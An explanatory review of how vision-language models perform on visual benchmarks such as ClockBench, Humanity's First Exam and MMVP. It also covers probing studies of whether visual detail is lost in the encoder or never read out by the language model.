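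The difference can affect rankings too. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, also gives models three attempts but counts a task only if all three are right. It found that models with similar pass@3 rates differed in how consistently they succeeded. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, was right on all three attempts for 103 of 161 tasks. The models could run code and inspect the images with tools, so their scores are not comparable with HumanSightBench's, but the results show why pass@3 should be reported with a measure of consistency.

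### A year of reading clocks

Progress is easier to see with a test that stays the same while models change. ClockBench, which Alek Safar launched in September 2025, comes close to being such a test. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, Safar drew 180 clocks in 36 designs, some with Roman numerals, mirrored dials or colourful backgrounds. Thirty-seven of the clocks show impossible times, and models should answer that these are invalid. Safar keeps the full set private so that developers can't train on it.

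| Date | Best model | Clocks read correctly, in % |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 39.4 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 High | 50.6 |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 66.7 |

Five people averaged 89.1% at the launch. The second row comes from an older leaderboard on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page, the third from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and the last from Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026).

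The figures are not perfectly comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3% at launch but 18.9% on the older leaderboard, and the human score rises from 89.1% to 90.7%, so the test or its scoring must have changed. Gemini's shift of about six points accounts for only a small part of the 53-point rise.

At the launch, the median human error was three minutes, while the best model's was an hour and the weakest models' was about three hours. Random guessing would also give a median error of three hours, because a reading on a twelve-hour dial can be wrong by at most six. The models' difficulty was in reading the time from the picture. When they did read a clock correctly, they nearly always succeeded at follow-up tasks such as adding time or converting to another time zone.

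More reasoning did not reliably improve scores. On the older ClockBench leaderboard, the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-235B scored 39.4% and the reasoning version 14.4%. On BabyVision, the reasoning version scored slightly higher. The two later ClockBench leaders both ran at high reasoning settings, so whatever held back the earlier reasoning models was not permanent.

Illingworth argues that the gap narrowed because clock faces are easy to generate with the correct answers. This is plausible, since developers can draw their own clocks even though Safar's pictures are private. But Stanford HAI describes an experiment where training on 5,000 artificial clocks improved models on familiar styles but not on photographs, distorted dials or thinner hands. ClockBench includes many odd designs, so a model that went from 13% to 67% on it probably learned more than one style of clock. The results don't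 show whether it also got better at reading other dials, such as pressure gauges.

### Ten years of describing pictures

Progress is much greater over a longer period and on a more ordinary task. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compared nine models from 2017 to 2025, ending with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, on 100 everyday photographs from COCO and 100 film stills of complicated social situations. In one still, a boy yelps and laughs as a nurse gives him an injection. The 2017 model's description was "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man." A 2024 GPT model correctly described a medical professional giving a young patient an injection and the patient reacting energetically.

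For each picture, 20 people wrote a description and 50 others voted for the best. Murlidaran and Eckstein turned the winning description and each model's description into vectors and measured how similar they were. On the film stills, the four older models' descriptions did worse than even the lowest-ranked human ones. The five newer models' descriptions came close to the top-ranked human ones on both sets of pictures. The newer models also did well on 100 pictures that had never been online, so memorized film scenes can't explain the result.

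The newer models had almost stopped overlooking relevant objects, misidentifying or inventing objects, and leaving out objects they had recognized. These mistakes matter most to a description. Descriptions in which the researchers found no errors had an average similarity of 0.71 to the best human description, compared with about 0.4 when the model had overlooked, misidentified or invented an object.

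This doesn't conflict with the low scores on puzzles, because the task is much less strict. The models had to give a one-sentence best guess at what was happening and leave out objects that didn't help explain the scene. An object counted as relevant only if the winning human description mentioned it. A model could write an excellent description of a street scene without being able to count the windows, read a distant clock or follow one cable among several. Murlidaran and Eckstein warn against concluding that the models generally see as well as people.

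The models still commonly made the error of relying on different parts of a picture than people did. To measure this, the researchers covered a third of the picture at a time, recorded how much each description changed, and checked whether the same regions mattered to the model and to people. Each picture's correlation uses only three numbers, so a mismatch on any one picture could easily be noise.

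## Humanity's First Exam and what extra reasoning adds

Most of the tests so far use only pictures, so a low score can't show whether a model is worse at seeing than at other easy tasks. Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues at Google launched on 24 November 2026, has 316 questions that include a picture and 228 that are text only. They ran 18 models at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. The results show how much extra thinking helps on each kind of question.

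### Sixteen right answers out of sixteen

The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that test the same skill. In one family, the pictures show words in multicoloured letters. The original asks for the colour of the second letter of every word, and the variants ask about the third letters, the vowels and the second consonants. Other families involve counting mugs that aren't steaming, following an arrow or reordering a string of text.

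Each family has four questions, and each question is attempted six times. Those six attempts are used to calculate the question's pass^4 score, the chance that four attempts at it are all correct. The family's score is the product of its four pass^4 scores, which is the chance that all sixteen attempts are correct. A single mistake among the family's 24 answers lowers its score from 1 to 1/3.

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their family scores averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family score, 92.4%. Some drop is inevitable because all sixteen answers have to be right, and its size depends on how the errors are spread. A model that is right 97% of the time should pass 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of families if its errors are independent. If it always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, repeating the question changes nothing. The expected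 score is then 0.97⁴, or 89%, as long as failing one question in a family doesn't make failing the others more likely.

| Score in % | Single attempt | Family score if all errors were independent | Family score if each question were always right or always wrong | Actual family score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 70 | 91 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 65 | 90 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 59 | 88 | 85.8 |
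| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 59 | 88 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 49 | 84 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 34 | 76 | 73.7 |

The actual scores are much closer to the always-or-never column. If errors were independent, the top five models would have lost about 40 points on average, but they lost 14. The strongest models therefore mostly fail the same questions repeatedly.

GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest example of a model that fails on the same questions each time. On average, it had a 97.9% chance of getting a question right at least once in four attempts and a 97.5% chance of getting it right all four times. Most of its failures came from about eleven questions that it almost never solved. Weaker models are less consistent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had an 83.6% chance of getting a question right at least once but only a 52.6% chance of getting it right all four times. Across all 18 models,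 Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the lost family score to questions that a model never got right and half to those it got right only sometimes.

Humanity's First Exam also concludes that frontier models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because the top models succeed at least once in practically every family. But one success in sixteen attempts is a very low standard, which a model that guessed right a quarter of the time would meet in 99% of families. Succeeding on one variant doesn't guarantee success on the others either. When one of the top twelve models made any mistake in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four questions. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which drew 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three questions combined drew only 11.

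### How people did

The human solvers correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions that stayed in the test, and 12 of the 18 models scored higher in a single attempt. People scored lower than these models although the filter favoured them by keeping only questions that most of them had solved.

If people made independent mistakes at this rate, they would get all sixteen answers right in 21% of families. Their real score would surely be higher, because some people are more careful than others and some questions are harder. But Kelly and colleagues did not measure a human family score, so we can't call GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% worse than human.

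People and models find different tasks hard. Before the filtering, people were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on maths and symbol manipulation (76%). The models scored 83% on vision and 98% on maths and symbol manipulation. The human and model figures come from different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. People's mistakes were typically slips, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence.

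### What went wrong in the wrong answers

Humanity's First Exam used Claude Fable 5.2 to sort the models' errors by cause, giving it one failed response for each combination of model and question, along with the picture and the correct answer. It classed 73% of wrong answers as errors of visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the classification and put visual errors at 72%.

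The 73% depends partly on the mix of questions, since 58% of them include a picture. It also mostly reflects mistakes by weaker models. The top five produced only about 9% of the wrong answers, while GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite together produced a third. But the best models have trouble with pictures too. GPT-6.2 Astra's family scores were 98.3% on maths and symbols and 90.2% on vision, and Gemini 4 Carbon's were 97.5% and 69.9%.

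Two judges can agree on the cause of an error and both be wrong, because they see only the picture and the response. The "visual perception" category here therefore covers both lost detail and failed readout, and perhaps some reasoning mistakes.

Of 303 counting failures, 173 were off by one or wrong in a single element. In 16% of all failures, the mistake involved something partly hidden or overlapping, such as keys bunched on a ring, much like the crowded shapes in BlindTest. In another 8%, models solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, as they did with the five-legged dogs in VLMBias.

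### More thinking helps mostly with text

To compare reasoning effort, each of the 18 models was given all 544 questions six times at its low setting and six times at the highest setting tested. The table shows family scores at both settings for five of the models. The last row gives the average gain across all 18, calculated from their individual scores.

| Family score in %, low → highest effort | Maths and symbols (40 families) | Reasoning and language (18) | Space and position (27) | Vision (51) |
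|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2 → 98.3 | 88.9 → 88.9 | 72.3 → 90.1 | 83.7 → 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1 → 97.5 | 63.1 → 83.7 | 67.9 → 73.1 | 66.8 → 69.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.8 → 87.0 | 52.8 → 88.9 | 53.3 → 71.6 | 66.9 → 66.7 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 85.5 → 93.3 | 88.9 → 83.7 | 50.4 → 62.4 | 62.1 → 47.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9 → 85.3 | 34.5 → 78.1 | 22.1 → 56.8 | 35.9 → 55.7 |
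| Average gain in points | 23.2 | 17.5 | 14.7 | 3.8 |

Extra reasoning raised scores about six times as much on maths and symbols as on vision, and eight of the 18 models scored lower on vision at the higher reasoning setting, some slightly and some clearly. Scores rose by only 1.9 points on object counting and 2.0 on following arrows and pointers. A few models improved much more on vision, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which each gained about 20 points.

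A lack of room to improve can't explain the difference. At low effort, Gemini 4 Argon was 33 points short of a perfect vision score, and more effort didn't raise that score, while its maths score rose by 39 points. With only 51 vision families, a change of a few points in one model could easily be chance, but the same pattern across so many models is harder to attribute to chance. It also fits results from 2025, when early reasoning models did no better on BlindTest than their non-reasoning counterparts.

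However, a higher effort setting lets a model think longer without forcing it to. GPT-6.2 Astra used an average of only 204 thinking tokens per answer at its highest setting. The averages combine all the tasks, so they don't show how much extra thinking went into the pictures. The gain on vision may be small partly because models didn't think much longer about the pictures. That explanation is less plausible for Gemini 4 Neon, which went from 787 thinking tokens to 9,852 on average while its vision score fell from 81.8% to 77.3%.

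Even a low-effort setting includes some thinking, and a little thinking can help with pictures a good deal. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which could run with thinking switched off, scored 14.9% on vision that way. The low setting roughly doubled this to 30.5%, and the high setting added nothing further (29.2%). On maths and symbols, the same three settings gave 2.2%, 56.5% and 69.6%. Thinking may help with pictures because many of the visual questions also have a text step. To name the colour of every second consonant, for example, a model has to work out which letters are consonants as well as see their colours.

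The "space and position" category makes the distinction even less clear. Most of its families concern how objects are arranged in a picture or a described scene, and these gained 13.1 points. Extra reasoning evidently helps more when a model has to work something out from the layout than when it has to count objects or see where an arrow points.

### Several cars and one answer

Humanity's First Exam infers the cause of a mistake from the answer. A more direct approach is to check what a model can report about a picture and then whether its answer takes that into account. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Seeing Is Not Enough*, using ambiguous questions about photographs, such as "What color is the car?" when the photograph shows several cars of different colours. They counted an answer as right if it listed the possibilities or asked which car was meant. Their main set includes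 457 ambiguous questions about COCO photographs.

The researchers compared a plain question with three alternatives. The first told the model to list the candidates before answering. The second marked the candidates on the picture. The third also marked them, then had the model inspect them, judge whether only one fit, and decide whether to give a single answer.

| Gave a single answer anyway, in % | Plain question | List first | Marks only | Marks and procedure |
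|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.5 | 54.7 | 98.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.8 | 48.9 | 90.2 | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.6V | 99.0 | 62.0 | 95.0 | 12.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.0 | 10.0 | 24.0 | 11.0 |

Dai and colleagues call the problem a "process failure", in which a model has the evidence but doesn't base its answer on it. Models gave a single answer more than 95% of the time when asked the plain question, and between 10% and 85% of the time after listing the candidates. The abstract incorrectly gives the 95% figure for models that had already listed the candidates. Many responses still named several cars and then chose one, which poor vision doesn't easily explain.

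It is less clear that the models reasoned badly. Someone who asks about "the car" often means the most prominent one, and a plain question doesn't include an instruction to point out the ambiguity. The procedure does, so the last column may mainly show that models follow this instruction when they are given it. They did not treat every question as ambiguous, since all five still answered at least 99% of the unambiguous questions correctly. To do that, they had to tell one candidate from several, so the visual information was available to them.

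The same researchers built VPAC-Bench, a set of photographs of activities in which the model has to name the current stage. One picture shows two skiers, and the model must decide whether they are getting ready or already skiing. In four of the nine kinds of activity, all five models answered 60 questions each. On changes of physical state, they averaged 26.7%. When the prompt included the two stages the picture lay between and what to check, the average rose by 53.3 points. The gains on the other three kinds were between 21.7 and 35.0 points.

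These gains are weaker evidence that the models had already seen what they needed, because the hint came from the correct labels and knowing which two stages to choose between is part of understanding the picture. On physical changes, naming the two stages without saying what to check added 29.3 points, so part of the gain came from having fewer options. But on traffic scenes and the use of objects, the two options alone lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, and the instructions on what to check produced all of the gain. When three of the models had to identify the two stages themselves, they did barely better than with a general procedure (47.8% against 46.1% on physical changes).

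For those three models, a simpler prompt that focused only on the visible evidence raised accuracy on physical changes from 29.4% to 51.1%, slightly more than the full general procedure did. On a true-or-false test of spatial relations, the full procedure raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 44% to 87% but lowered Mistral-Small's from 73% to 70%. Gemini's 44% is below chance, so something other than poor vision may have lowered it. For example, the limit of 700 tokens per answer could have cut off its reasoning.

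### Marks that help a model count

In the ambiguous photographs, marks alone barely helped four of the five models. Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues' *Forgotten Polygons* (2025) combined marks with a prompt that referred to them step by step, and GPT-4o's accuracy at counting the sides of irregular polygons rose from 7% to 93%.

Rudman and colleagues attribute the original failures to quick, memorized associations rather than deliberate reasoning. They suggest that models "have neither learned the concept of 'sides' nor effectively process visual inputs". GPT-4o's 93% accuracy with the marks makes it less likely that it hadn't learned the concept, unless it was counting the marks without connecting them to sides. The marks give each part of a smooth outline something distinct to refer to, as words did for the cells of BlindTest's grids, so they may make the picture easier to read as well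 as making the reasoning more deliberate. Both the picture and the prompt changed between the 7% and 93% results, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

The method is also limited in practice because someone has to place the marks correctly, and a person or program that can mark every side of a polygon can already count the sides. To benefit without help, a model would have to draw the marks itself, and it would probably fail to mark any side it misses.

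### Running code and looking closer

A model can also use a tool for part of the work. Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Blind-Spots-Bench*, using questions that students in a graduate AI course had proposed in October 2025 because the chatbots of the time got them wrong. The test has 235 questions, including 43 about pictures, and the researchers removed questions that current models solved easily. On text-only questions, they let eleven models run Python code up to five times.

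Eight of the eleven models improved. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 9.0 points and GLM-5.1 gained 7.6, but GPT-5.4 lost 5.3, or about six questions. The researchers read through the failures and found that the code was often correct but the model had given it the wrong input, for example by miscopying a string. The same problem arose with drawn graphs, where a program was of little use without a correct list of edges.

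With a picture, the model has to supply even more of the input. It can copy a string from the question into a program, but it has to read the number of objects or the route of a line from the image before a program can use that information. Code that processes the pixels directly could avoid this step, at least for clean drawings, but Santelmo and colleagues did not test tools on the picture questions.

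The best models found picture questions harder than text questions. GPT-5.5 scored 84.0% on text and 58.7% on pictures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83.3% and 66.9%. The best score on the 21 object-counting questions was 57%. Students chose both kinds of question because chatbots got them wrong, so the gap between text and pictures depends partly on which questions they submitted. The picture scores have standard errors of more than six points, so it is uncertain which of these two models is better on picture questions.

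Neither Humanity's First Exam nor Blind-Spots-Bench tests cropping or zooming in, which might correct miscounts better than code because it shows a model a small area in more detail. Kelly and colleagues gave their models no tools. The closest evidence comes from older models, which gained little from enlarged pictures in BlindTest but did better in VLMBias after researchers removed the backgrounds. In VLMBias, however, the researchers had already decided which part of the picture mattered. A model that crops for itself has to find that part first, and a bias towards the usual answer, such as four legs for a dog, may keep it from zooming in.

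## Whether detail is lost in the vision encoder or never read out

When a model answers that two separate circles touch, the vision encoder may have lost the gap between them, or the language model may have failed to read it from the encoder's output. A better encoder could fix the first fault, but it will do little for the second until the language model learns to use what it already receives. There is good evidence for both faults, mostly from open models whose vectors researchers can inspect.

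### Pictures that CLIP can barely tell apart

Much of the case against the encoder comes from Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?* Most open vision-language models then used CLIP's encoder, so the researchers searched two large image collections for pairs of pictures that CLIP confuses. They measured how alike two vectors are by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They did this once with CLIP and once with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, and kept a pair if

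CLIP similarity > 0.95 and DINOv2 similarity < 0.6

DINOv2 checks whether the pictures differ. If they do, but CLIP gives them nearly the same vector, CLIP must have encoded at least one of them poorly.

The researchers picked 150 of these pairs and wrote questions about a visible difference in each, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" The resulting test, MMVP, has 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it is right about both pictures, so random guessing scores 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, which would come to about 92% of pairs if their mistakes were independent. GPT-4V and Gemini were the only models to beat random guessing, and GPT-4V still scored more than 50 points below people.

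GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine visual patterns. To find out whether larger dual encoders had outgrown the problem, Tong and colleagues then had ten of them match pictures to short descriptions, with 15 pairs for each pattern. These are the results for the original CLIP and two larger models:

| Pairs matched correctly, in % | CLIP (0.4 billion parameters) | SigLIP (0.9 billion) | EVA-02 (5 billion) |
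|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13.3 | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| Presence of specific features | 13.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| State and condition | 20.0 | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| Quantity and count | 20.0 | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Position and relations | 13.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Structure | 20.0 | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Text | 6.7 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Viewpoint | 13.3 | 53.3 | 33.3 |

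The researchers conclude that scaling up helps only with colour and state. The results are less clear-cut, since SigLIP gained 40 points on viewpoint and a single pair changes a score by almost seven points. But none of the ten models scored above 27% on orientation, specific features or text.

LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two vision-language models that use CLIP's encoder, tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7. This suggests that they inherited CLIP's weaknesses, but the correlation rests on only nine points, and some patterns may be hard for any model. MMVP also consists of image pairs chosen because CLIP confuses them, so it shows that CLIP has such blind spots but not how often they matter in ordinary pictures.

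A similarity of 0.95 also does not prove that a detail is gone. Two vectors that similar are still 18 degrees apart, which can be enough for a trained classifier to separate them. CLIP's similarity also compares only one summary vector per picture, while LLaVA receives hundreds of patch vectors. The patch vectors may still encode which direction a dog is facing even if the summary vector does not.

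### Adding a second encoder

If CLIP's encoder is the problem, a model should improve when it also gets vectors from DINOv2. Tong and colleagues tested this with LLaVA, either by blending the two encoders' vectors in a fixed proportion or by interleaving both sets of image tokens, so that the language model receives two tokens for each part of the picture.

| LLaVA's vision encoder | MMVP (pairs correct, in %) | Instruction-following score |
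|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 5.5 | 81.8 |
| Blend of 25% CLIP and 75% DINOv2 | 18.7 | 75.8 |
| DINOv2 only | 13.4 | 68.5 |
| Both, interleaved | 16.7 | 82.8 |

Interleaving roughly tripled the MMVP score without harming the model's ability to follow instructions. It also doubled the number of image tokens, from 256 to 512, but the extra tokens can't explain the gain, because a version of LLaVA with 576 tokens, all from CLIP, scored only 6.0%.

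All of these scores are still below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that gives the same answer for both pictures of a pair gets no credit, so LLaVA's 5.5% suggests that its answers seldom depended on the picture. LLaVA also scored 50.0% on POPE, the yes-or-no test of whether an object is in a photograph. CLIP is good at recognizing objects, so something other than the encoder must have limited LLaVA's performance.

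LLaVA-1.5's results support this. It also uses a CLIP encoder, but with a newer language model and more training data. It scored 85.9% on POPE and 24.7% on MMVP, almost 19 points more on MMVP than LLaVA scored with images of the same size. Adding DINOv2 to LLaVA-1.5 raised its MMVP score to 28.0%, a gain of five pairs out of 150. In this experiment, better training of the rest of the model raised the MMVP score far more than adding a second encoder did.

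### Encoders that beat the models built on them

A linear probe tests more directly whether the encoder has kept a detail. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained probes on two small open models, Phi-3.5 and the smallest LLaVA-OneVision, using BlindTest's two-circle and line-crossing pictures. The probes were right at least 99.47% of the time on the vectors leaving both the encoder and the connector, so neither component had lost the information about the gap between the circles or the line crossings.

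Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Hidden in plain sight*, mostly without trained probes. They joined each of four encoders to the same language model, Vicuna, and trained only the connector. Because this left the encoders unchanged, the researchers could test each one with and without the language model.

Three of the six tasks require matching a marked point in one picture to one of four lettered points in another. To test an encoder alone, the researchers compared the patch vector at the marked point with those at the four options and chose the option with the highest cosine similarity. The full model was given the same problems as multiple-choice questions, first with the pictures and then with a blank image.

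| Accuracy in % | DINOv2 alone | Full model | Full model, blank image | CLIP alone | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point in two views of a scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Match a part of two different objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Match parts with the same use | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| Say which of two objects is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
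| Match an art style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 |
| Find the picture of a different object | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 |

Every full model did worse than its own encoder on every task, and often no better than without the picture. Each model also chose much the same answer letters with and without the picture. Fu and colleagues found a similar drop in InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, whose developers trained the encoder together with the rest of the model.

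They then tested three possible causes. The first was that the image vectors deteriorate as they pass through the language model. But the same simple comparisons worked about as well on the vectors at most of its layers as on those leaving the encoder, although some scores dropped sharply at the last layer. The second was the wording of the prompt. They placed up to ten trainable vectors before the question and trained them on 1,000 examples of the task, which helped only a little.

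The third was the language model's use of the vectors. Fu and colleagues retrained the encoder, the connector and the language model separately. On most tasks, retraining the language model raised accuracy more than retraining either of the other two. It also did the most to correct the skewed choice of letters and, according to the project's web page, *Hidden in plain sight*, to improve the model's attention to the image. This is good evidence for a readout failure, because the answers improved while the encoder's vectors stayed the same.

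The size of the gap is less informative. The encoder's test was easier because the researchers supplied the exact locations of the points, while the full model had to find the markers and read the letters. The models were also weak by design. Vicuna dates from 2023, nobody had adjusted it to work with images, and five of the six tasks required it to compare several pictures.

### Angles that come out as 45 degrees

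In June 2026, *Anchored, Not Graded*, by Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues, applied the probe method to a continuous quantity, the slant of a surface. The test images showed folded surfaces covered in polka dots, with no shading or outline. People can judge the slant from how the dots shrink and flatten, though not very accurately. Open models from six families mostly gave one of a few answers, such as 0° or 45°, whatever the picture showed. Describing the cues in the prompt didn't help, and neither did four labelled examples.

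The researchers then averaged the image tokens that enter the language model and fitted a linear formula that predicts the slant from this average. They trained it on 2,000 pictures and tested it on 400 others, using the measure

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a formula that always predicts the average slant. R² was 0.83 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 0.89 for both LLaVA-1.5-7B and PaliGemma-3B, with average errors of 10 to 15 degrees. The language models had therefore received a fairly good measure of the slant, and their answers hardly reflected it.

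Probes at each layer of Qwen's encoder predicted the slant more accurately up to about the middle, where R² peaked at 0.88, and less accurately after that, with R² at 0.77 in the last layer. R² rose again to 0.83 after the connector merged neighbouring patches. A connector cannot add information about the picture that the encoder left out, so some of the apparent loss in the late layers must have been information that was still there in a form the probe could not use.

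The probe had an unfair advantage over the model because it was trained on 2,000 labelled pictures. After fine-tuning on the task, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average error fell from 48.3° to 4.7°, well below the probe's 14.5° on the same model. It also gave 171 different answers to the 400 test pictures, up from three, although they still clustered around certain values. The original gap therefore reflected a lack of training on this task, not a limit on what the model could learn to read out.

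The study also includes Chameleon, an early-fusion model. The slant was easy to read from its image tokens in layers 12 to 30, but R² dropped to 0.07 at the last layer. Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues take this to mean that the final step of producing language discards the slant. This doesn't follow, because the answer doesn't depend on the last layer's output for the image tokens. The text tokens draw on the image tokens in earlier layers, where the slant was still readable.

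### Following left and right through the layers

Researchers can locate a readout failure within the language model by probing successive stages. *Response Wide Shut?*, for example, compares a model's answers with the results of probes on the encoder, the connector and the language model's output. In *Sophon*, Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026) did this layer by layer and then retrained parts of the model to see which ones mattered.

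Each Sophon picture shows a scatter of blue points and a red copy that a program has shifted, resized or rotated. One question is which way the red points should move to line up with the blue ones. The pictures contain no familiar objects, so models can't infer the answer from general knowledge. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 47–52%, which is about chance. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77–83%, and untrained people scored 84–94% on seven of the eight parts.

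Probes on the open models' encoders identified the direction of the change 83–85% of the time. Another set of probes was trained to tell left from right at each layer of the language model, using the vector at the position where the model is about to write its answer. These were right 80–86% of the time at the last layer in all four models, and about as often at the earlier layers.

They also checked which answer the models ranked higher at each layer. Between "left" and "right", the models ranked the correct word higher only 48–51% of the time. Even when a model answered wrongly, the correct word was always among its ten most probable words, and typically second. The models had evidently identified which words could answer the question but not which one the picture supported.

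The language models could also do the reasoning. When LLaVA-NeXT received the coordinates of the points as text, its accuracy on direction rose from 41% to 85% in the simplest version of the task.

Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised the open models' scores by 25 to 35 points. To find out which layers were responsible, Gazak and colleagues split each language model into its earlier layers and its last few (the first 23 and the last five in LLaVA-OneVision, for instance). Training only the earlier layers produced 96–102% of the gain from training the whole language model, while training only the last layers produced −3% to 17%. When they fine-tuned the encoder as well, undoing its changes afterward moved accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

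Training the last layers did surprisingly little, given that a probe could already tell left from right there. The direction the probe found was almost perpendicular to the one that makes "left" more probable than "right", and it stayed that way in the repaired models. After training, the earlier layers must have supplied the information in some other form that the unchanged last layers could use, so the signal the probe found may have played little part in the repair.

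The fix also didn't generalise well. Accuracy fell by 11 to 30 percentage points in three of the four models when the points had new colours, and training on shifts in a square grid didn't reliably carry over to circular coordinates.

### A comparison that reaches the answer and one that does not

Matching a point between two pictures requires comparing them, a step that a single picture doesn't require. Most open models encode each picture separately, so only the language model can make the comparison. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhaoning Zhang, 2026) traced this comparison through several newer open models. In its task, a mark in the first picture indicates a shape or point, and the model has to choose the match from four lettered options in the second.

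Zhaoning Zhang begins by warning that a probe can beat a model's answers even when the correct result has reached the model's output. Suppose a model is so biased towards "A" that it always answers "A", but its probability for "C" rises whenever C is correct. A probe would easily beat the model's answers, although the model has done the comparison and only a fixed bias towards one letter hides the result. Zhang therefore calibrates the output first, using separate examples to fit a correction to the probabilities of the four letters. If the calibrated answers are as good as the probe's, the original gap isn't evidence of a deeper failure.

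This happened with Qwen3-VL-2B on familiar shapes, where calibration closed the gap completely. The results for the larger Qwen3-VL-8B were more varied:

| Accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B in % | Answers | Calibrated answers | Probe at the answer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an exact copy of a squiggle | 41 | 43 | 64 |
| Match a point in two views of a scene | 77 | 78 | 80 |
| Match a part of two different objects | 44 | 46 | 43 |

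With squiggles, a gap of 21 points remained. The language model had compared the shapes, and the result had reached the position where the model writes its answer, but the answer didn't reflect that result.

Matching parts of different objects, such as the left legs of two animals, failed at an earlier stage. The probe at the answer position did no better than the calibrated answers. But directly comparing the image tokens at the correct locations was 16 points more accurate than the probe, so the image tokens contained information about the match that never reached the answer position.

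That direct comparison needs careful interpretation because it is given the relevant locations. It scored 100% on squiggles, even with vectors taken straight from the encoder. But the copies are identical pixel for pixel, so matching their vectors is trivial, and the score is almost no evidence of what the language model could do. Being given the locations may also have inflated the encoders' scores in *Hidden in plain sight*, though less so, since the pictures there were not exact copies.

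A lack of words for the shapes doesn't explain the gap between the probe and the answers either. This is relevant to BabyVision's claim that models lose what they can't put into language. Qwen3-VL-8B did better on shapes with names, at 63%, but so did the probe, so the gap was almost the same size. The model could also name the marked shape and find the letter of a named shape when asked to do each separately. Based on its accuracy on these two steps, it should have got about 82% of the full task right.

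Zhaoning Zhang traced the comparison to 32 attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens. Training only these heads, about 0.02% of the model, raised accuracy on parts of different objects from 43% to 71%. This confirms that a small change inside the language model can repair much of the failure. The evidence that these particular heads are special is weaker, because training random heads in the same layers reached 68%, and lightly training all the layers reached 79%.

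### What a successful probe leaves open

To test whether a model uses the information a probe has found, a researcher has to change that information and see whether the model's answer changes.

Zhaoning Zhang did this by erasing the part of the vector that the probe relied on, and separately by making it two or four times as strong. Neither edit changed accuracy by more than 0.2 points on questions about squiggles or about two views of a scene. The result on scenes is more surprising because Qwen3-VL-8B got 77% of those questions right, so it must have been using some information about the match, but evidently not the part the probe had found. A probe and a model may therefore rely on different information even when they agree.

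The warning about calibration also applies to the other studies. In Sophon, a model that always answered "left" would be right half the time on balanced questions, even if its preference for "left" weakened whenever "right" was correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed this kind of habit when it answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 rotation questions. A score near 50% therefore doesn't establish by itself that the information failed to reach the output. *Hidden in plain sight* provides stronger evidence of that failure, because the trainable vectors before the prompt should have been able to correct a simple preference for one letter, but they helped very little.

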